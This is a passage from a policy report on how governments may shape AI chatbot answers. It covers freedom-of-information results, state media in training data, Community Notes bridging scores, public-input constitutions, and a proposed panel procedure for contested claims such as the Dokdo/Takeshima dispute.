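The Board does not know what caused the differences. Suzor, a member of the Board, thinks in *An Export We Don't Want* that companies' failure to check their models properly could explain many of them. His explanation fits the uneven results better than deliberate censorship does, but it also means that nobody made a decision that a user could challenge.

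The study used only a few prompts, all in English, and tested models without the instructions and filters of a finished chatbot. Newer models have since replaced several of those it tested. The results are therefore a poor guide to which chatbot is the most censored today, but they do show that restrictions on speech can affect users abroad.

### Sixteen requests for information

The Board also asked governments directly whether they had tried to influence models. It sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, describes the requests in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026).

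In its requests, the Board asked agencies whether they had sought users' prompts or models' replies from AI companies. It also asked whether they had told companies to make a model produce or withhold particular information, or promote or avoid particular opinions and factual claims. It requested the legal basis, data and examples as well. No agency supplied what the Board asked for.

| Agency | Response |
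|---|---|
| All six agencies in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of the four in India, and Britain's Home Office and media regulator | Said they had no such information or no relevant policy |
| India's Election Commission | Cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal |
| London's Metropolitan Police | Had no relevant policy, and would not confirm or deny holding the other information |
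| Britain's science and technology department | Said the request would cost too much, then did not answer a narrower one |
| South Africa's communications department | Sent no formal response |

Many of the twelve agencies in the first row may have told the truth, since an agency that has never contacted an AI company has nothing to disclose. But an official who applies pressure by telephone may also leave no document, so the answers can't establish whether any of these agencies pressured a company. The Election Commission's reliance on trade secrets suggests that it had some dealings with a company, though these could have been ordinary.

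The Board chose countries where such requests usually work, which left out China and other governments that disclose less. It also asked no agency in South Korea, Japan or the United States.

Companies reveal little more. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to restrict content. Asare-Kyei says there is almost no information about what the governments wanted.

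The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to the finished product, and to tell users when a law or official pressure has affected an answer. A company can tell users this fairly easily when the cause is a filter or a standing instruction, but it is much harder when the cause is training data, because the company may not know which answers a particular set of documents changed.

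### Company values, national laws and competition

Some people will object that there is no neutral model for a state to capture because companies already impose their own values, and this is largely true. In the Board's tests, Claude Opus 4 mostly declined to give political opinions, while Grok 4 Fast almost never declined. Their developers' choices probably explain much of the difference. Users can't vote on these choices and usually can't appeal them, so a company's control can have most of the features of capture.

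Unlike a company, a government can apply one rule to every provider in the country, block foreign alternatives and imprison critics. Company bias is a good reason to require companies to keep records and allow appeals too, but not to let a ministry settle contested facts. A captured model gives users the government's preferences as well as the company's.

A second objection is that states have the right to make laws and AI companies should obey them. Many of the risks in China's companion standard, including discrimination, defamation and the misuse of personal information, would be familiar to a European lawyer. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and few people would say it has captured a chatbot that complies with this ban. The term "capture" would be useless if it covered every legal duty.

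A law is easier to defend if its text is public and specific, an independent court can review how officials apply it, and it affects only people in the country that made it. Germany's ban meets the first two conditions. A ban on harming the national image is too vague for anyone to know in advance which facts it covers. The Oversight Board adds a test from international human rights law, which gives political criticism especially strong protection. Not every government accepts that test; China, for example, has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it.

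The hardest part of applying one country's restrictions to a model is confining them to that country. A social media company can hide a post in Thailand and leave it visible in Australia. An AI company can do something similar with a filter or a standing instruction for Thai users. But if the restriction is in the model's parameters, it applies to that model's users in every country.

The Board's figures partly support the last objection, that competition will limit capture because users can leave a model that hides things from them. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Xi, the user could have gone to Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 Fast. Competition works less well when a model gives a slanted answer instead of refusing, because the user has no reason to look elsewhere. It also does little inside China, where every service offered to the public has to follow the same measures.

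Competing models may share a slant too, if their developers collect the same text. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from large web collections that developers use for pretraining. Among the English pages from state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The sharpest rise came after 2024, probably because independent broadcasters had begun to block the software that collects web pages, while government-controlled outlets mostly had not.

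All state media together made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, so the rise is less alarming than it looks. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to earlier years, when some outlets were more independent, but the share still rose from 33 to 82 per cent with the 2022 ratings.

The problem is larger in languages with less text. State media supplied 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian pages and 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur ones, and in both languages more than half of these came from controlled outlets. Someone who asks in Uyghur can switch chatbots and still get answers based on much the same official text. Search can add to the effect. When the researchers asked models about territorial disputes and gave them a country's state media articles, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most of all when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

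## Who could decide for language models, and by what procedure

A company that refuses to let a ministry settle a contested claim still has to give its users an answer. It could choose the answer itself, or leave the choice to a panel of scholars from the countries concerned, an independent board, a representative sample of the public, or an open community of editors or raters. A good decision-maker would know the subject, have no stake in the outcome, be accepted by the people affected, and work fast enough to handle thousands of claims. None of these candidates meets all four criteria, and neither does the government that asked for the change.

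### Companies, governments and experts

The developer could decide most quickly, because it can change its own product within hours and use other models to check thousands of reports. But an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes the design of leading models as the work of a handful of employees using "internal, opaque, and unsettled processes". Published rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec help because critics can quote them when the company breaks them, but the company can also rewrite them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that OpenAI spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised ads in January 2026. A developer could likewise reverse a rule on disputed territory if the rule drew objections in a large market.

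A government often has the best archives, but South Korea would be judging its own case if it decided who owns Dokdo, which Japan also claims. A ministry is more useful as a supplier of evidence than as the judge.

Scholars from both countries know the most about a shared dispute, and on a joint panel each side can catch the other's mistakes. But such panels are slow. The German-Polish commission took four years to complete its recommendations. At that pace, a panel could handle a few important disputes, but not a ministry's list of 5,000 objections.

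An independent board without expertise in Korean history could still review how a company reached its decision. The Oversight Board already does this for Meta, which asked it whether to extend a crowdsourced fact-checking programme beyond the United States. The Board accepted the request on 19 November 2025, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, and gave its advice the following year. A board that takes months over one question is much better suited to appeals and general rules than to individual answers.

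### How Community Notes selects a correction

The programme Meta asked about copies Community Notes, which runs on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, a principle called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind it:

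predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general. The rater intercept, iᵤ, is higher for someone who rates most notes as helpful. The rater factor, fᵤ, and the note factor, fₙ, place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for, and it is used as the note's score.

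The software infers people's viewpoints from the existing ratings, without being told who is on which side. It finds the values that best predict those ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close together. It also penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a note that divides the camps gets a large factor and a small intercept, while a note that both camps like gets a small factor and a large intercept.

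A note appears under a post only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. In an invented example, two notes each have 40 ratings, 36 "helpful" and 4 "not helpful".

| | Note liked by one camp | Note liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the first camp | 36 of 36 | 18 of 20 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the second camp | 0 of 4 | 18 of 20 |
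| Note factor | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Note intercept | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

A simple vote would give both notes 90 per cent. The example assumes an overall mean of 0.3, rater intercepts of 0, and rater factors of +1 in one camp and −1 in the other. It takes the strength of the penalty from *Needs More Ratings*, where Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. The second note's average rating is 0.9, which is 0.6 above the overall mean. Multiplying 0.6 by its 40 ratings gives 24, and dividing by 49 (the real and imaginary ratings together) gives 0.49. For the first note, the factor explains most of the ratings, leaving an average of only 0.19 per rating, which the penalty reduces to 0.15.

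The imaginary ratings also delay good notes. A note rated in the same proportions as the second note would need about 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte found that, of some 530,000 notes that had failed only because of their intercept, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in this group, 44 per cent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

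Published notes seem to work. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a selected note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who did not. But X publishes only about one note in ten. Meta had published 6 per cent of more than 15,000 notes by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. Most published notes also arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, whereas half of a post's reposts come within about 6 hours on average. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of the notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 were later hidden as more ratings came in.

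Coverage is worst on the subjects that governments argue about. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 27.2 per cent of notes on scams, but only 12.6 per cent on Ukraine and Russia and 6.3 per cent on Israel and Gaza. They also found that a single scale of viewpoints is not enough. The model captures differences between left and right, but not a second difference among raters, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions.

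This would matter for Dokdo, because left-wing and right-wing Koreans disagree about most things but seldom about the islets. If the model learned its scale from Korean domestic politics, a note stating that Dokdo is Korean could win approval from both ends and count as bridging, even if no Japanese user had seen it. The same could happen with a Japanese note about Takeshima. Andreou and Sirivianos found no general disadvantage for the two languages, since X publishes 14.2 per cent of Korean notes and 14.7 per cent of Japanese ones, but half of the Korean notes have 15 ratings or fewer. Only 1,921 of the 2.3 million notes are in Greek, so the system hardly operates in that language.

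Bridging also measures agreement rather than evidence. A note stating a settled claim can fail because one camp rejects it, and a mistake that both camps share can pass. Organised groups can exploit bridging too. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 per cent of raters suppressed helpful notes they had targeted. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns of particular risks in repressive states and during some elections and conflicts. A government is most likely to organise raters in these settings.

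The method is therefore better for testing the wording of a language model's answer than for deciding what is true. If Korean and Japanese raters both find a description of the dispute fair, its wording has passed a useful test. Open communities can also handle a lot of material, especially with help from AI. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that drafts notes, revises unapproved ones after one hour and again after three, and deletes those that people rate badly. Corrections are now easy to write, but there are too few people to judge them.

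### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write rules for a model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model revises and compares answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they replaced the company's list with one from the public.

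A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding one. This produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

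The researchers chose statements with support in both of the main opinion groups, rather than simply the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 90 per cent of both groups agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 95 per cent of one group agreed but only half of the other, it was 0.475, even though most participants were in favour. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

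About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. Explaining settled facts and withholding opinions on contested questions is close to what a developer would want, though the researchers chose the prompts for these examples to bring out differences.

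The experiment had no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is still a kind of majority rule over those who disagree. The scoring reduces this problem for any group the software detects, but with only two groups, it does not help a minority spread across both.

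OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers using OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political, sexual and graphic content and about criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI drafted changes to its rules from these disagreements and adopted only some of them. It made the final decision through internal review and did not ask participants whether the drafts reflected what they had meant. Participants had to read English, which would exclude most of the people with strong views on the islets.

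Later work tests how to make such input more representative or cheaper. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trained small models on ratings from panels balanced to match the American population. The most strictly balanced panel produced the best model, as judged by another language model using a constitution that also came from a representative American sample. The result shows that a balanced panel reflects American preferences better, but not that it makes a model's answers more accurate.

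In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents interviewed people and then argued for them in a group discussion. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part in person, but they rated being represented by agents well above giving their views to a single AI. Agents could in principle attend thousands of discussions. But in simulations, people had more influence if they told their agents to write long messages or cooperate less, so a well-advised ministry could gain an advantage over ordinary citizens.

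A representative sample of the public is well placed to set general rules, such as whether a model should describe both sides of a territorial dispute. But it has no special knowledge of who owned the islets before 1905, and a vote on that question would mostly reflect the voters' nationalities.

### The candidates compared

| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Thousands of claims |
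|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Broad but shallow | Exposed to markets and governments | Weak | Hours or days | Yes |
| Requesting government | Good archives, one side's view | None in its own dispute | At home only | Fast | Yes, for its own requests |
| Joint panel of scholars | Best | Depends on who appoints it | Good if both sides accept the members | Months or years | No |
| Independent board | Good on procedure | Fairly good if its funding is secure | Moderate | Months | No |
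| Representative public | Weak on facts, good on values | Good | Strong among the people sampled | Weeks or months | Only as general rules |
| Open community | Uneven | Good until a group organises | Moderate | Hours or days, if enough people rate | Yes, in large languages |

The candidates' weaknesses differ enough that a combination would work better than any one of them. The public can set the general rules, the developer can fix plain errors under those rules, and a panel can settle the few important disputes. Raters can test the wording, and a board can hear complaints about all the others.

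### A possible procedure

The procedure below combines elements of court rules, textbook commissions, Community Notes and the public-input experiments, but no developer is known to have used it as a whole. The time limits and numbers are only illustrations. Suppose South Korea's foreign ministry asks a developer to make its chatbot stop calling Dokdo disputed and say instead that the islets belong to South Korea.

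The developer would first enter the request in a public register, with the ministry's name, the chatbot's original answer, the change requested and the evidence. It would then try to reproduce the error before judging it, as South Korea's reporting scheme did. The developer would also register its own planned changes on contested subjects, since a company's corrections can be as one-sided as a ministry's.

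Staff then split the request into separate claims and sort them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for national AI models, with each rule marked as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Under this proposal, anyone who wants a rule marked as contested must show that the disagreement survives informed discussion and that evidence could not settle it. For factual claims, a developer could require an objector to produce evidence that a competent scholar would take seriously.

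| Claim in the request | Kind | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea administers the islets. | Settled | Staff confirm it and fix any answer that says otherwise |
| The islets belong to South Korea. | Disputed legal status | The panel considers it |
| No dispute exists. | False if it means that nobody disagrees | Staff reject it as a fact, but the chatbot may report it as South Korea's position |
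| The chatbot should say "Dokdo". | Choice of wording | The panel proposes a rule and raters test it |

Most requests would probably end here, because they concern a wrong date, name or number. Many would also repeat one another. Arora and colleagues found that 140 of 340 claims corrected on X reappeared on Bluesky, and that software could match old notes to new posts with about 73 per cent precision. A developer could use similar software to group requests, with a person checking the matches, so that one finding on Dokdo covers hundreds of complaints.

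Next, the developer notifies Japan's foreign ministry and publicly invites anyone else to submit evidence within 60 days. Historians, local fishing communities and civic groups can reply. If Japan does not reply, the developer uses the position on the foreign ministry's website.

A panel of seven then examines the claim to sovereignty. Historians' associations, not ministries, choose two members from each country, and those four agree on three from elsewhere, including an expert in international law. The panel lists the facts that all its members accept, then sets out where they disagree. It doesn't vote on who owns the islets. Any member can add a dissent. Beltoft and colleagues recommend that the same body draft both the main text and the minority version, because a separate, weaker team would hurt the minority's case in a way readers might not notice. The dissenters should still have to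 approve the text that carries their names.

The developer turns the finding into a target answer, which the panel checks:

> South Korea administers the islets it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. Both countries claim them and disagree mainly about whether Korea already owned them when Japan incorporated them in 1905. No international court has ruled on the question.

Korean and Japanese raters then say whether this is a fair description. To avoid the problem with domestic politics, the software has to compare raters by country as well as by viewpoint. A low score from one side sends the wording back to the panel but cannot remove a fact the panel found to be settled.

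Before release, the developer compares the chatbot's answers with and without the correction in every language it supports. Fifty questions in 40 languages, asked ten times each, would give 20,000 answers for each version. The questions would include direct ones about the islets, ones that use a loaded phrase, and requests for a museum label or a school lesson. They should also cover other island disputes, squid fishing and criticism of both governments, to catch side effects. A model from another company can grade the answers, with native speakers checking a sample. The developer sets the pass mark before it sees the results.

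It then publishes the request, the finding, the dissents, the target answer and the test results, and links to them from the chatbot's answer. This lets a user in Seoul who dislikes the word "claim" at least find out who chose it and why.

South Korea would probably appeal. An independent board could ask whether the panel ignored evidence, whether staff misclassified a claim, or whether the correction changed the model's other answers. It would send a faulty decision back to a panel with different members, but wouldn't rule on the islets' history itself. A historian with a newly discovered map could appeal on the same terms as a ministry. The Global Network Initiative recommends that AI companies disclose government interventions where feasible and give users a way to complain.

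The finding expires after five years, or sooner if the two countries agree to go to court. It has a time limit because research advances, as it did within ten years of the French and German historians' agreement about 1914. When the finding expires, the developer withdraws the document or, if it used training records, restores the copy of the model it saved before training on them.

### Objections

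South Korea might refuse to take part because it holds that there is no dispute to judge, so notifying Japan and appointing a panel would already reject part of its case. But the chatbot has to say something, and silence would also favour one side. The developer can proceed without either government as long as scholars from both countries are willing to serve, though this is harder when a government punishes scholars for disagreeing with it. Exiled and foreign experts can fill some of the places, and the panel should state in its finding who was unable to take part. If a government orders a change by law, the developer can confine it to that country and tell users, as OpenAI's localisation rules require.

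Minorities with no state have the opposite problem, because nobody notifies them. A representative sample of 1,002 people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and raters who speak the group's language may be just as scarce. Any community should therefore be able to enter a request or an objection in the register without a government's support, and the developer should pay for translation and expert help. The developer would also need to hear from more than one organisation in each community, as California's dispute over Hinduism showed. In England's syllabus conferences, a minority's view can be lost within a larger group. Recording the minority's dissent would prevent this, though a dissent has less force than a veto.

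Panels may also reach agreement by leaving subjects out, as the German-Polish commission did with Katyn. Publishing dissents doesn't solve this if nobody dares to write one. The panel should have to list every subject it left out after someone raised it, and an outside historian should compare the finding with the evidence in the register to check for gaps. Beltoft and colleagues add that records of losing positions make capture easier to detect, because outsiders can see whether the same group loses every time. None of this protects a scholar whose government reads the record, so some objections would have to come from people abroad.

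Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, and ignore the procedure. A ministry that lost before the panel could fine-tune such a model and give it to schools. The procedure can't prevent this, but if the findings and test questions are public, a teacher or journalist can put the same questions to the ministry's model and see where the answers differ. The ministry might train its model to pass the published questions, so testers should keep some questions private. Developers could also use the findings for free, including small companies that couldn't afford a panel.

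Much of this work might be unnecessary if chatbots looked up documents and named their sources. The Global Network Initiative's advice is consistent with this approach. The group warns that government conditions on what goes into a model are likely to have disproportionate and unintended consequences, whereas limits on outputs can be narrower. But somebody still has to decide which documents the search ranks first and how the summary describes them, and Naver's summary about Dokdo went wrong at this stage. Somebody also has to decide what happens when a false claim has a respectable-looking source.

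Retrieval makes the procedure smaller. The panel mainly produces a page that a chatbot can cite and a reader can open, with links to both governments' statements. The developer also needs far fewer training records.
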